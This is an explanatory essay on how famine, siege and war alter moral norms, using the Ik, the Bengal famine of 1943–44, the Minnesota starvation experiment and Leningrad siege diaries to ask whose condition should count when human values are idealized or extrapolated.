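# How famine, siege and war change moral norms, and what this means for extrapolating human values

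## What exactly changes when hardship changes a moral norm?

A moral norm is a rule about right conduct that people in a group expect one another to follow and that they enforce by blame or punishment. Most groups have such rules about sharing food, looking after the old and leaving other people's belongings alone. Famine, siege and war strain these rules. A household that would have fed a neighbour's child in an ordinary year may turn the child away in a bad one, and people who used to despise thieves may come to admire a skilled one. Anthropologists and historians have described many such cases, and psychologists and economists have looked for milder versions in experiments. The cases bear on an old philosophical dispute about whether people in different circumstances really disagree about right and wrong or only face different problems. They also bear on the newer project of working out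 what people would value under better conditions than the ones they live in.

The word "change" covers several different things here, and an invented case helps to separate them. A family in a city apartment house bakes every Friday and gives a loaf to the old couple next door. The other households on the staircase also share with anyone who has less, and they gossip about those who don't. Then an army surrounds the city, and by the third month the family keeps all its bread. At least five different things could have happened, so a visitor who concluded that the norm of sharing had collapsed might be wrong.

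### Five things that may have changed

Perhaps only the facts and the family's options have changed. The flour ration now makes only one slice of bread per person, or a sniper covers the landing, or the family has heard (rightly or wrongly) that the old couple next door gets parcels from a son in the garrison. The family may still be following the same rule as before, such as "give when you have more than you need", which no longer requires it to give the couple a loaf. If so, the family should start sharing again once its situation or beliefs change back, for example when it gets a sack of flour or learns that the rumour about the parcels is false.

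A family may stop sharing food because it has lost the capacity to act, and a sack of flour would not change that. The mother may mean to take a loaf to a neighbour but be too weak to stand for long. After months of hunger and broken sleep, she may forget, or scream at a knock on the door and be ashamed of it an hour later. The signs of lost capacity are a failed attempt and a willingness to let somebody else do the job. If a nephew offers to carry the loaf and she hands it over gladly, neither a shortage of bread nor a change in what she thinks she owes was stopping her.

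The third candidate is a change in what people on the staircase expect of one another and enforce, and only this is a change in the norm itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden, kept in place by social sanctions. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives a more exact account. A social norm exists when enough people believe that it applies to a type of situation and expect enough others to follow it there. People then prefer to comply, but only as long as those expectations hold. Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral rules, which a person may keep following whatever others do. The sharing norm on the staircase is a social norm in this sense, though it concerns right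 conduct.

Conduct alone is poor evidence of expectations. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, a people of starving hunter-gatherers. Turnbull reported that they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and claim a favour later, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. If the report is right, the Ik shared very little but the norm of sharing was still in force, since people wouldn't go to such trouble to avoid a rule that no longer applied. In the besieged city, the norm likewise seems to hold if the family bakes with the curtains drawn. If it eats in full view and the neighbours neither ask for food nor grumble, the norm has probably gone.

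What people judge permissible is a separate matter. The father may privately think the family does wrong every Friday, even though nobody on the staircase would now reproach him. Or he may think that no one with hungry children owes bread to anybody. To find out, one has to ask him, preferably about a family in another street, because he has a motive to find his own refusal acceptable. If he answers that refusing is wrong but that nobody could blame them for it, he is excusing the refusal while still judging it wrong.

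The last thing that can change is a person's values, meaning what they care about for its own sake rather than the rules and acts that serve it. The family may care about the old couple as much as it ever did and still refuse them bread, because it cares more about keeping its own child from starving. The best evidence comes from acts that require little sacrifice, such as letting the couple sit by the stove, warning them about shelling, or grieving when one of them dies. If the family has stopped doing these things too, and feels neither regret nor any wish to resume once the siege is over and it has enough food, a change of values becomes the more likely explanation, though exhaustion or grief could look much the same for a while.

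One of these changes can trigger another, which makes the simple tests less reliable than they look. Bicchieri treats sharing and cooperation as situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone can gain jointly. People follow a norm of cooperation as long as they expect enough others to do so, and fall back on narrow self-interest when that expectation fails. Suppose half the households on the staircase run out of flour and stop giving. The other half see fewer loaves go out and cannot tell the destitute from the hoarders, so they expect less of their neighbours and give less themselves. After a few weeks nobody shares, including those who still have flour. This can happen without anyone coming to think hoarding is decent or caring less about the old couple. Sharing might not resume even after a delivery of flour, because each household would wait for the others to begin, so a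 failure to resume does not prove that anyone's values have changed.

### Acute scarcity, lasting scarcity and famine

How long a shortage lasts affects which of these changes to expect. Acute scarcity is a sudden shortage that threatens survival and that people expect to end. Lasting scarcity is a shortage that people expect to continue and organise their lives around, often for generations. The besieged family remembers the Friday loaves and may see its present conduct as a temporary exception. Where scarcity has lasted for generations, children learn their rules under it, and there may be no earlier practice to return to. A strict rule about guarding the household's grain could then be ordinary morality there. Flour deliveries are also a weaker test in such places, because people who have always planned for hunger have good reason to store a windfall.

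Famine is normally a form of acute scarcity. Atkins (2020), in *Famine*, notes that most writers think of famines as lasting months, or perhaps a year or two, whereas chronic undernourishment is a long-term condition of more than 800 million people. Atkins also explains that the popular definition of famine, a rise in deaths from mass starvation in a region, works badly because disease usually kills more victims than starvation does, and because famines can occur where there is food that the hungry cannot afford or reach.

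The standard working definition of famine comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale maintained jointly by UN agencies, aid organisations and regional bodies. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets three thresholds for an area. At least 20 per cent of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children must be acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people per 10,000 must die each day. In the invented city of 100,000, that would be 20 deaths a day, or about 7 per cent of the population if the rate held for a year. The IPC uses "acute" to describe how severe a food crisis is, not how long it lasts, so a crisis that has lasted decades can be acute on the IPC scale and still be lasting scarcity in the sense given above.

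Famine in this sense is a classification of an area, so it doesn't show how hungry any particular person there is. FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, an explanation by an American early-warning network, says that a household with an extreme lack of food is in "Catastrophe", and that only an area can be in "Famine". Nutrition Insight's *Sudan famine confirmed* reported famine in the besieged towns of El Fasher and Kadugli. By May 2026, according to the IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026), no area of Sudan was in Famine, yet some 135,000 people were in Catastrophe. The two towns had improved largely because starving people had left them. A survey in the locality of Um Baru found 52.9 per cent of young children acutely malnourished, far above the threshold, but an area must meet more than one threshold to be classified as in Famine. In late November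 2026 the UN's food agencies still saw a risk of famine in parts of Sudan and South Sudan, as allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots As Conflict Continues to Drive Risk* (2026) records. Anyone studying how hunger affects moral judgement therefore needs to know how hungry the particular people were, because some residents of a famine area eat well and some people outside one starve.

### The judged situation and the judge's condition

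When the besieged family says that keeping the bread is all right, two things have changed since the days of the Friday loaf. The act now takes place in a siege, and the people judging it are starving. The siege is part of the judged situation, meaning the circumstances of the act. Starvation is part of the judge's condition, which also includes whether the judge is safe or afraid, and informed or not. The situation and the condition usually change together, but they can be separated because people can judge acts in situations other than their own.

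Let V(a, s; e) be how a judge in condition e ranks act a done in situation s. The semicolon separates what is judged from the condition of the judge. Two situations and two conditions give four cases.

| | Refusing bread in peacetime | Refusing bread in the siege |
|---|---|---|
| **Fed judge** | V(refuse, peace; fed): the family before the war, talking about a stingy neighbour | V(refuse, siege; fed): a cousin abroad, or the family itself ten years later |
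| **Starving judge** | V(refuse, peace; starving): the besieged family, remembering that stingy neighbour | V(refuse, siege; starving): the besieged family, on its own refusal today |

Accounts of moral change under hardship mostly compare the top left cell with the bottom right. Before the war the family ranked sharing above refusing, and now it ranks them the other way round. Both s and e change in that comparison, so we need the other two cells to tell which of them matters. If the well-fed cousin also ranks refusing above sharing in the siege, the situation is enough to explain the reversal, and we needn't suppose that hunger changed anyone's moral judgement. If the cousin still ranks sharing first, something about the judge matters. If the starving family now thinks that even the peacetime neighbour did nothing wrong, its change of mind extends well beyond the siege.

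The facts, the options and the neighbours' expectations all belong to s. The expectations belong there because the family has to take them into account, just as it does the price of flour. Bodily weakness belongs to s when the cousin judges the family, and to both s and e when the family judges itself. No letter stands for values alone, because V records rankings, and two people with the same values can rank acts differently if one knows more or is thinking more clearly.

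Economists already use a similar scheme for tastes. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) distinguishes the state in which people will consume something from the state in which they predict how much they will want it. One of its examples is an experiment from *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), in which office workers chose a healthy or unhealthy snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. Some chose while hungry and others while full. Among those who would be hungry when the snack arrived, 78 per cent chose the unhealthy one if they were hungry when choosing, and 56 per cent if they were full. Among those who would be full when it arrived, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. Both states made a difference, and because the experiment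 covered all four combinations, we can see how much each contributed. The experiment concerned crisps and apples, and afternoon hunger is far milder than starvation, so the results don't give an estimate of how far starvation shifts a person's moral judgement, but the design does show how to look for such a shift.

Fed judges of siege conduct can be unreliable too, because they may misjudge what the siege is like. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people not on dialysis guessed that life on it would rate 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In the snack experiment, people who were full made the opposite error and underestimated how much hunger would affect what they wanted. The cousin abroad could therefore imagine a misery that people in fact get used to, or underestimate how strongly hunger drives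 them. Some disagreements between fed and starving judges will be about the facts of s.

### Idealized and extrapolated values

To idealize someone's values is to ask what that person would value under improved conditions, such as full information and calm reflection. People do something similar when they discount what they said in a rage or because of a false rumour, and treat their considered view as a better guide to what they care about. For the mother in the besieged flat, idealization could mean asking what she would think of keeping the loaf if she knew how long the siege would last and how much food the old couple had, and could think about it without fear. Theories of idealization differ over which improvements to make.

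Extrapolation starts from the present psychology of a person or a whole population (what they want, how they react to cases, how they change their minds when they learn something) and works out what they would value once idealized. A study of the mother's psychology in the third month of the siege would record different reactions from a study made the spring before, and it is an open question whether the two would lead to the same values after enough information and reflection.

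Hardship poses a problem for both procedures because someone has to choose e, the judge's condition. In the snack experiment, the appetite that counts is the one the person will have when the snack arrives, so Loewenstein and colleagues can call the influence of present hunger a bias. Nothing comparable settles whose condition counts when the question is whether a family may keep its bread. Judges who are fed, safe and calm are free of the terror and exhaustion that impair thinking, but they may not grasp what the siege demands, and some of their generosity may depend on never having had to go without. The starving know the situation at first hand but are in poor shape to weigh it. Giving fed judges more information may not solve this, because fully understanding starvation might require being, for a time, in something close to the starving person's condition. If fed and starving judges rank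 the same acts in the same way, the choice of e does no harm. Where their rankings differ, whoever does the idealizing has to choose a condition and defend that choice with a reason that does not already assume one of the two verdicts.

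## What happens to sharing and care during famine?

The besieged family is invented, but anthropologists and historians have recorded how people behaved in many real famines. In *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), the anthropologist Robert Dirks reviewed this literature, citing nearly 200 works. He argued that when communities run short of food, the way people treat one another tends to go through the same three phases: alarm, resistance and exhaustion. He took these phases from physiology, where Hans Selye had proposed them as the body's response to prolonged stress.

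### Alarm, resistance and exhaustion

In the alarm phase people are anxious and restless, and they help each other more than they did before the shortage. Thomas, Paine and Brenton, who later merged Dirks's phases with another review, describe people reviving old ties and making new ones, nearby and in other districts. People also tend to insist more firmly on their usual rules and traditions. They still have the strength to protest, so most food riots and rebellions happen in this phase. According to Public Anthropology's *Current Anthropology 1980*, a collection of summaries of that year's articles, Dirks thought that cooperation rises and then falls within the alarm phase, as people become more irritable.

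In the resistance phase, people save their energy and see less of each other. They share only with their household and close relatives, and stop giving to the poor, the chronically ill and the old. They hide their stores and claim to have run out, so a visitor can no longer count on a meal. They press for the repayment of old debts, which causes resentment. Theft and violence become more common, but the family remains intact.

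In the exhaustion phase, even members of the same household hoard food from each other, and some families abandon, sell or drive out their children and old people. Young people may form gangs to forage or rob. According to Public Anthropology's summary, a starving person at this point cares about nobody else. But Thomas and colleagues report that some sharing often survives even in the most extreme conditions.

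These phases describe what people do, not what they expect of one another. A household that hides its grain and lies about it presumably expects its neighbours to blame it for not sharing. Someone who calls in a debt is also appealing to a rule that both sides know. So the norm of sharing probably survives well into the resistance phase, though it may cover fewer people. The exhaustion phase is much harder to interpret, because a parent who leaves a child behind may be breaking the village's rules or following one that nobody had needed in better years.

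Fourteen scholars commented on Dirks's article when it appeared, most of them favourably. Some wanted a more specific model and a more systematic approach. Others thought Dirks had neglected cultural differences, such as regular religious fasting, which might prepare a community for hunger. They also asked for more work on how power affects the distribution of food. Dirks agreed that the work was sketchy and attributed this to a lack of data, but defended its generality because the model was meant to hold in any local environment.

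That generality makes the model hard to test. Dirks pointed out that testing it would require watching a community go from plenty to scarcity and back, but famines are unpredictable, so anthropologists are rarely there before one begins. Some of the sequence probably combines observations from different famines. Dirks also noted that well-off households may hardly feel a famine that is killing their neighbours, so a single village could contain people in all three phases at once.

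Rangasami, in *The Study of Starvation and Famine*, describes famine as a long process in which the victims give up their land, labour and rights in exchange for food, and other people profit. This account challenges the common picture of famine as a sudden breakdown. Some communities where famines recur have an established arrangement by which a person becomes a "famine pawn". In this account, families break up and take to the road only at the end, when their patrons no longer gain anything by keeping them alive. An observer who arrives at that stage sees people deserting their kin but not the years of pressure that came before.

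Rangasami also cites the anthropologist Raymond Firth, who found that people in societies organised around kinship condemned theft but kept order by not punishing thieves. They reasoned that even a thief had grievances and rights, and would not have stolen otherwise. This is closer to excusing the thief than to giving up the rule against theft.

Evidence from more recent African famines suggests that people can keep enforcing a duty to share when they are very hungry. *Music and the politics of famine* reports that in Jonglei and Warrap, two states of South Sudan, people expect extended families to share food until none is left. Songs shame families over the suffering of their members, and chiefs' courts in Warrap have made people give food to their hungriest paternal relatives. *Facing famine* concludes that in Somalia in 2011, how well people survived depended most on their social connections.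 Many Somalis died because international banking rules stopped their relatives from sending money. Nothing suggests that those relatives had stopped caring or stopped recognising a duty.

De Waal (1990), in *A Re‐assessment of Entitlement Theory in the Light of the Recent Famines*, adds that social collapse in African famines usually follows violence. If so, some of the conduct Dirks attributed to a lack of food may be an effect of war. De Waal also observes that many people go hungry rather than sell assets they cannot do without. A household that turns a neighbour away while it still owns an ox can therefore look heartless to an outsider, even though its members are skipping meals to keep the ox for next year's ploughing.

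### What hunger does by itself

In a famine, hunger comes with fear, disease and the sight of other people dying. The Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45 separated hunger from most of these. Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, recruited 36 healthy young male volunteers, all conscientious objectors. The men ate a normal diet for some weeks, then roughly half as much food for six months, then a controlled rehabilitation diet for 12 weeks.

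According to a short account in Anthropology News, the men lost more than a quarter of their body weight. Their hearts slowed, and they became anaemic, extremely weak, apathetic, depressed and irritable. They quarrelled, withdrew from company, thought obsessively about food and felt irrational hatred for other people.

The men in the Minneapolis experiment were hungry, but they were not living through a famine. They knew that the experiment would end and that no one else would starve if they ate. In the notation used for the besieged family, their condition e changed while the situation s stayed much the same. The experiment is good evidence that hunger alone can produce the irritability and withdrawal that Dirks described in whole communities, which makes it less likely that these come only from distrust or a change of culture.

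We can learn less about care from the experiment. The men had no children to feed and no beggars asking them for food, and people who volunteer to starve for research may be unusually willing to suffer for others. Moods can also change without moral judgements changing, since a man can hate the person across the table and still think it wrong to take his bread.

### The Ik and the "culture of selfishness"

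The best-known account of a people who stopped caring for one another is Colin Turnbull's *The Mountain People* (1972), based on fieldwork among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda between 1964 and 1967. Turnbull called the Ik "the loveless people" and reported that they neglected the weak and snatched food from their own relatives. He wrote that mothers turned their children out at three to fend for themselves, and put babies down carelessly, half hoping that a predator would take them.

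Turnbull knew there was a famine but did not think it explained what he saw. He believed that the Ik had adapted to lasting scarcity by developing a culture of extreme individualism, which they would pass on. He therefore recommended that the authorities round up the Ik, regardless of age, sex or kinship, and resettle them in groups of about ten in distant parts of Uganda, so that their culture would disappear. His book was widely read. Richard Dawkins used the selfishness of the Ik as an example in *The Selfish Gene*, and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on Turnbull's account. Many Ik know what Turnbull wrote about them and resent it. *Setting the record straight on The Mountain People* (Townsend, Cronk and Aktipis, 2020) quotes a young Ik leader, Charles Oodong, who wants the portrayal corrected.

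The linguist Bernd Heine visited the Ik in February and March 1983 and sometimes had the impression of "dealing with an entirely different people" from the one Turnbull described (quoted in Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020, *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*). Heine also criticised Turnbull's methods and listed many factual errors. The visit was short, and what Heine saw in 1983 cannot show that Turnbull misreported what happened in 1966. But it does count against Turnbull's explanation. The Ik had been through another famine and a cholera epidemic only two years before Heine came, so if hardship had produced a culture of selfishness, Heine should have found it easily.

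Cathryn Townsend, the 2020 study's lead author, lived among the Ik for most of 2016 and returned in 2017 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money from day to day. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe in earth spirits that bring misfortune on people who don't share. They also feel obliged to take in any Ik who badly needs a home, and one community permanently accepted a widow and her baby daughter from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid Ik villages.

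The Ik told Townsend that it is customary to share more in the dry months, which they call the hunger season, when the fields produce nothing and granaries run low. One man explained that anyone who kept a whole granary for himself would run out anyway, and then nobody would share with him. This custom fits badly with Turnbull's theory that scarcity had made the Ik selfish. But the hunger season comes every year and people plan for it. Dirks warned that ordinary seasonal behaviour can look much like the start of the alarm phase, and the Ik accept that in a severe famine many people will die and little can be done about it. We therefore can't infer from this custom how much they shared in 1966.

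### What the games with the Ik can show

Townsend and colleagues compared the Ik with other peoples using the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. They recruited 120 adults in 18 villages and gave each twenty coins worth 2,000 Ugandan shillings in total, about 50 US cents or a day's wage. Thirty people played the plain game as a control. Another thirty were told that the recipient was in need, perhaps old and hungry. A third group first answered questions about the earth spirits and whether the spirits trouble people who don't share. The last thirty answered the same questions and were also told that the recipient was in need.

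In the control game the Ik gave away 23.3 per cent of the money on average. The average across 17 comparable studies in other societies was 35.4 per cent, but the Ik result lies within the prediction interval of 18.9 to 51.9 per cent, the range where the true average of another such study would be expected to fall. Neither the needy recipient nor the spirits alone made a statistically significant difference, but the group that had both gave significantly more than the control group (p = 0.002).

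The comparison with other societies is a weak test of generosity. An interval that wide would exclude only extremely selfish or generous groups, and the Ik are near its lower end, about 12 percentage points below the average. Townsend and colleagues also compare the average for all four versions of the game, about 30 per cent, with 27.7 per cent in a much larger collection of mostly Western experiments. They pooled the four versions because that collection includes many kinds of framing, but 90 of the 120 Ik players had just heard about need, spirits or both. The most common choice across all four versions was to give nothing.

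On the other hand, the game may make the Ik look less generous than they are. They routinely share food and shelter, but they associate cash with trade and often can't afford treatment at a clinic. Giving secretly to a stranger is also unfamiliar in a society where people share openly with those they know. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found a similar contrast among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who gave little in dictator games but shared constantly in ordinary life.

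Players given the combined framing had just discussed spirits that punish and heard about an old, hungry recipient, so they could easily have guessed what the researcher hoped to see. They may have given more to please her, or because the two reminders together brought to mind a rule they already accepted. Either way, they seem to have recognised the rule, and 46 of the 60 people who answered the question about spirits said that spirits do cause trouble for people who don't share. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 30 players, all of whom happened to be in the village when Townsend came.

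Together with the fieldwork, the games are good evidence against a lasting culture of selfishness. They don't show what the Ik judged right in 1966, because the players were not starving and most, at an average age of 34, had not been born by then. In the terms used for the besieged family, they were fed judges in an ordinary year. We would need to know what starving Ik thought of a man who ate alone, and what they would have thought of him the year before. We could learn this from diaries like those people kept in besieged Leningrad, but for the Ik famine we depend largely on Turnbull.

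Following Dirks, Townsend and colleagues argue that starvation in 1966 took away people's physical capacity to cooperate, and that generous conventions collapsed as a result but had fully re-emerged within 50 years. Lost capacity is a good explanation for why someone stops walking to visit an old aunt, but a less convincing one for why someone snatches food from her, which takes some effort. It also doesn't fit Turnbull's report of people mending their roofs at night to avoid owing favours, which suggests that they had some strength left and still expected others to hold them to returning favours.

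So the norm of sharing may never have lapsed, even when few people were able to follow it. How it survived also suggests this. The young adults of 2016 must have learned from somebody that sharing is good, most likely from famine survivors or their children. If the survivors had come to think sharing was foolish, it is hard to see why they would have taught it. They could have revived the practice later because it was useful, but that would have been easier if they still remembered it as the right way to live.

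The historian Richard Waller describes a comparable recovery among the Maasai of East Africa. In the late nineteenth century, drought and epidemics brought starvation, war and a breakdown of social relations, but the Maasai returned to their system of mutual help when conditions improved. Anthropology News explains both the collapse and the recovery by noting that households can insure each other as long as misfortune strikes them at different times, but not when everyone is in need at once. Occasional hardship may even encourage sharing. Ringen (2019) cites a study which found that, in non-industrial societies, customs of sharing beyond the household were associated with occasional natural disasters that destroy food.

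Townsend and colleagues compare the Ik with the Irish. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Eating People Is Wrong* (2015), presents evidence that people ate human flesh during the Irish famine of the late 1840s, and there are records of cannibalism in many other famines. Nobody infers from this that Irish culture approves of cannibalism. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring a culture's values from what people do when they are starving. But the parallel is inexact, because famine cannibals were presumably a small minority, while Turnbull described how the Ik in general behaved.

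### Bengal, 1943–44: a rule about who must survive?

Turnbull's critics treat the desertion of children and old people as a departure from Ik morality. By contrast, the historian Paul Greenough argues in *Prosperity and Misery in Modern Bengal* (1982) that men who abandoned their dependants in the Bengal famine of 1943–44 were acting on moral principles that their society already had. Appadurai's *How Moral Is South Asia's Economy?* (1984) sets out Greenough's argument and raises objections to it.

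By 1943 a third of Bengali families had no rights in land and another two-fifths held less than two acres, so many people depended on wages, patrons and the rice market. When the grain market collapsed early that year, families first sold their property, then lost their work and their patrons. Household heads then stopped feeding some of their own dependants, who had to beg and in many cases starved. Women and children of low caste fared worst. The Bengal Relief Committee's records show that they made up most of the people who had to rely on free relief, and many were widows or wives whose husbands had gone.

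In Greenough's reading, rulers, landlords and husbands did this knowingly, not simply out of panic. They abandoned their dependants even though Bengali ideals required them to nurture those people. When they could no longer provide for everyone, men fell back on a morality of distress, *apad-dharma*, which put the continuation of the male line above the interests of women and children. A father who kept the last rice for himself could therefore believe that he was preserving the family. Greenough contrasts this with the European and American rule of "women and children first".

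Greenough's account and Dirks's lead to different predictions. If exhausted people abandon their dependants because all social ties have broken down, as in Dirks's account, then which dependants their culture values most should have little effect on whom they abandon. If abandonment follows a rule, as in Greenough's, men should abandon people in the order the rule prescribes, and well-fed Bengalis asked before the famine should have agreed that the male line comes first in an emergency. In that case, the 1943 famine created a situation to which a seldom-used part of the existing morality applied, and neither the norm nor the values behind it changed.

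Appadurai doubts that men who abandoned their families were always putting themselves first. When a family would starve if it stayed together, a father who sent his wife away or sold a child may have been trying to give each of them a better chance. Appadurai thinks this modifies Greenough's reading without overturning it. He puts more weight on another objection. Landlords had already abandoned the poorer families, which very probably made conditions so painful that the men in those families abandoned their own dependants. Greenough notices that the two kinds of abandonment are similar but says too little about how one led to the other. To the extent that the landlords' choices explain what the husbands did, we have less need of a special morality to explain it.

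Families could also have fed men first for a practical reason. Thomas and colleagues describe Hausa households in northern Nigeria, studied by Michael Watts, in which adult men received more of the food so that they could do the heavy work of cultivation. A Bengali family might have favoured its men for the same reason, without any belief about the male line. One could tell the two explanations apart by looking at how families treated men who were too old or too ill to work, since a family thinking about the next harvest would have little reason to feed them ahead of a healthy wife.

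Another difficulty for Greenough is that many Bengalis felt the famine was damaging their society's morals beyond repair. He quotes their horror at the sale of children and at women driven into prostitution. Horror alone doesn't refute him, since people can be appalled by something they think an emergency permits. But even if husbands and fathers accepted a rule, their wives may not have. Appadurai distinguishes between having a claim to food and having a say in who gets such claims. Women and children in Bengal had a claim but no say, so the pattern of abandonment is much better evidence of what male household heads thought permissible than of what the people they abandoned thought.

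## What did people under siege still judge right and wrong?

We mostly have to infer the moral views of the starving Ik and the starving poor of Bengal from what others saw them do. The evidence from Leningrad is better because hundreds of people kept diaries during the German siege, and many of them wrote down what they thought of their neighbours, their relatives and themselves.

### The winter of 1941–42

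The German army cut the last land route into Leningrad on 8 September 1941, and the siege lasted 872 days. About two and a half million civilians were still in the city, including 400,000 children. Bombers destroyed large food stores almost at once, and the authorities cut the bread ration five times in the following weeks. Elena Kochina, a teacher with a husband and a small daughter, recorded the last two cuts in her *Blockade Diary*. From 13 November, workers received about 300 grams of bread a day, and clerks, dependants and children about 150. A week later the rations fell to 250 and 125 grams. John Barber writes in the foreword to Sergey Yarov's *Leningrad, 1941-42* (2017) that half of this bread was sawdust, cellulose and other fillers, and that people got almost nothing else on their ration cards. According to Literary Review's *Ration Book*, Leningraders called the card for the lowest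 ration the *smertnik*, after the word for death.

The first people starved to death in late October. In January and February the death rate reached thirty times its peacetime level. It began to fall in March, and by spring the ration could keep a person alive, though people kept dying from the effects of hunger throughout 1942. Barber puts civilian deaths in the whole siege at 900,000, more than half a million of them in that first winter. Other estimates for the total range from about 800,000 to over a million. Half a million deaths between November and March would be roughly 13 per 10,000 people a day, more than six times the IPC's threshold for famine.

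Some people ate much better than others. A New York Review of Books review of Yarov's book and Alexis Peri's *The War Within* reports that 15 per cent of Communist Party members died, compared with nearly 40 per cent of the general population, and that no senior official starved. So the people judging right and wrong in the city included both the fed and the starving, and each group could see the other.

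### What Leningraders condemned and what they excused

Yarov, a St Petersburg historian, spent ten years on the siege and read hundreds of diaries, letters and memoirs. In Barber's summary of his book, he argued that collective morality degraded between late October and spring and the foundations of everyday ethics broke down. According to The New York Review of Books, the same book says that people's sense of right and wrong became much more acute, which sounds like the opposite. Both can be true if conduct got worse while judgement stayed the same or grew stricter. Yarov sorts the moral rules under headings such as honesty, fairness, charity and theft, and we can check each against particular cases.

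Lying about food was common. People who collected their family's ration would eat some of it on the way home and claim that the shop had cheated them or someone had robbed them. Kochina describes similar lying in her own home. In late November she had about 400 grams of millet left for her daughter, Lena, and noticed that it was disappearing. She hid it in the chimney, under the bed and under the mattress, but her husband, Dima, always found it. When she confronted him, he stared at the wall and said he didn't know what she was talking about. "At least don't lie," she shouted. The next day she caught him chewing the millet, and he said he couldn't help himself. Her anger turned to pity, because he had been giving her his lunch and so had begun to starve before she did. Two days later she was taking the millet with her whenever she left the house.

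Neither Kochina nor her husband Dima seems to have thought he was entitled to the child's food. He took it in secret, denied it, avoided his wife's eyes for days and finally pleaded that he had lost control. Kochina accepted this excuse but didn't permit him to continue. The family still recognized rules about honesty and feeding the child, and Dima felt some shame at breaking them.

Ideas of fairness changed more. Saving part of your own food for an emergency is prudent in peacetime, but in Leningrad, people on the highest ration who did this while others were dying around them seemed unforgivably selfish, although they were only saving what the rules allowed them. (Some hoarders starved to death because they didn't dare touch their reserves.) Even looking healthy became grounds for suspicion. "Anyone who does not look starved is a scoundrel," wrote the Leningrader Izrail Metter. People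 reinterpreted the old principle that nobody should keep what others need to stay alive, and made it more demanding by applying it to acts that had been harmless before the siege.

People became less charitable towards strangers, and stepped over those who collapsed in queues. According to another review of Yarov, in Times Higher Education, the group that people thought of as "us" narrowed to the immediate family and then, often, to oneself. This roughly fits Dirks's phases of famine. But there were exceptions. On 4 December Kochina was watching a long queue for macaroni that she had no hope of joining, and mentioned to an old woman in it that she had a small child at home. When the manager next counted off ten people, the old woman said that Kochina had been standing behind her and pushed her through the door. Kochina was the tenth, so the old woman stayed outside. Kochina could hardly believe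 it, even with the macaroni in her hands.

Her astonishment suggests that people no longer expected such help from strangers. They still admired it, and those who received bread from a hungry stranger remembered the giver warmly. So a stranger's help seems to have changed from something people could demand into something that amazed them. Yarov's article *For Me You Are the Most Close and the Dearest Person*, a study of gratitude during the siege, finds that Leningraders kept professing the value of helping relatives, the old, women and children even as ethical norms collapsed. What people profess may differ from what they care about, but it shows which rules they thought they ought to accept.

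David Hume thought that people starving in a besieged city would set the rules of property aside. Many Leningraders did, yet they went on condemning theft, and some kinds of theft became much more serious. The American Scholar's *The Worst of Times* points out that losing a ration card usually meant death, so stealing one amounted to murder. Almost everyone thought that stealing food from children was the worst crime, though staff in the orphanages did it. Some people kept a dead relative's body at home so that they could keep using the ration card, and this fraud is harder to classify. Barber, a modern historian, lists it among the terrible choices that the siege forced on people, but we would need the neighbours' reactions to know whether Leningraders saw it the same way.

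People also found arguments for breaking the rules, such as that food was wasted on somebody who was going to die anyway. A well-fed judge might accept this too, if a grandmother was past saving and her bread could keep a child alive. But the person deciding who was past saving was usually hungry and stood to gain from the answer. Yarov observes that being the first to behave immorally was difficult, but that such acts seemed less terrible once others were doing them. This fits Bicchieri's account of social norms, and it is the clearest sign in the Leningrad material that some norms themselves were weakening. Even so, people who need an argument for what they have done presumably still feel somewhat bound by the rule.

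Another of Yarov's headings, "coercion as a means of ensuring survival", covers standards that people kept up by compulsion. Kochina's diary has an example. In December she found a box of wallpaper glue made from macaroni waste, and Dima pushed a handful into his mouth. She tore the box away and said they would make soup with 100 grams a day, so that it would last ten days. He agreed, with some malice. She was making him follow a plan that he himself accepted as right.

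In public, people used force much more selectively. According to The New York Review of Books, the only offence that provoked collective action was jumping the queue outside a bakery. People who threw out a queue-jumper were protecting their own places, but anyone who intervened when a thief snatched bread from an old person leaving the shop would lose theirs, so nobody helped. Accusing canteen workers of theft was dangerous because they controlled the food. The silence of bystanders is therefore not evidence that they had come to accept theft. They still blamed thieves in private, but the public enforcement that had helped to maintain the norm had largely failed.

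### Contempt for "dystrophics"

Soviet officials used the diagnosis "dystrophy" for the many kinds of fatal weakness that hunger caused, and Leningraders began to call the visibly starving "dystrophics". These people moved slowly, lost their teeth and sometimes could no longer speak. Others looked at them with horror and fear, and robbed them. Times Higher Education quotes an observer who wrote that "they hate dystrophics, the starving".

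This contempt is the hardest part of the Leningrad record to explain as a change in conduct alone. A person who shared a 125-gram ration could starve, but people could feel pity without giving up any bread. If they stopped feeling even pity, they may have stopped caring about others.

There are other possible explanations. Someone slightly less starved could see their own future in a dystrophic, and might also have had good reason to fear that the dystrophic would snatch their food. Starvation also dulls feeling in general. Shepherd Express' *Leningrad 1941-42* quotes Yarov's remark that "apathy weakened the ties between people". A woman who searched flats for surviving children found people lying in a stupor beside dead relatives. Many families felt relief at a death because it left one less mouth to feed, and felt grief and guilt only after the famine had ended. This delay lets us compare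 how the same people responded to the same events while they were starving and after they had recovered. Their guilt returned without any new argument or information, which suggests that hunger had suppressed their concern for others without destroying it. But this doesn't show that the same thing happened to everyone who despised the starving.

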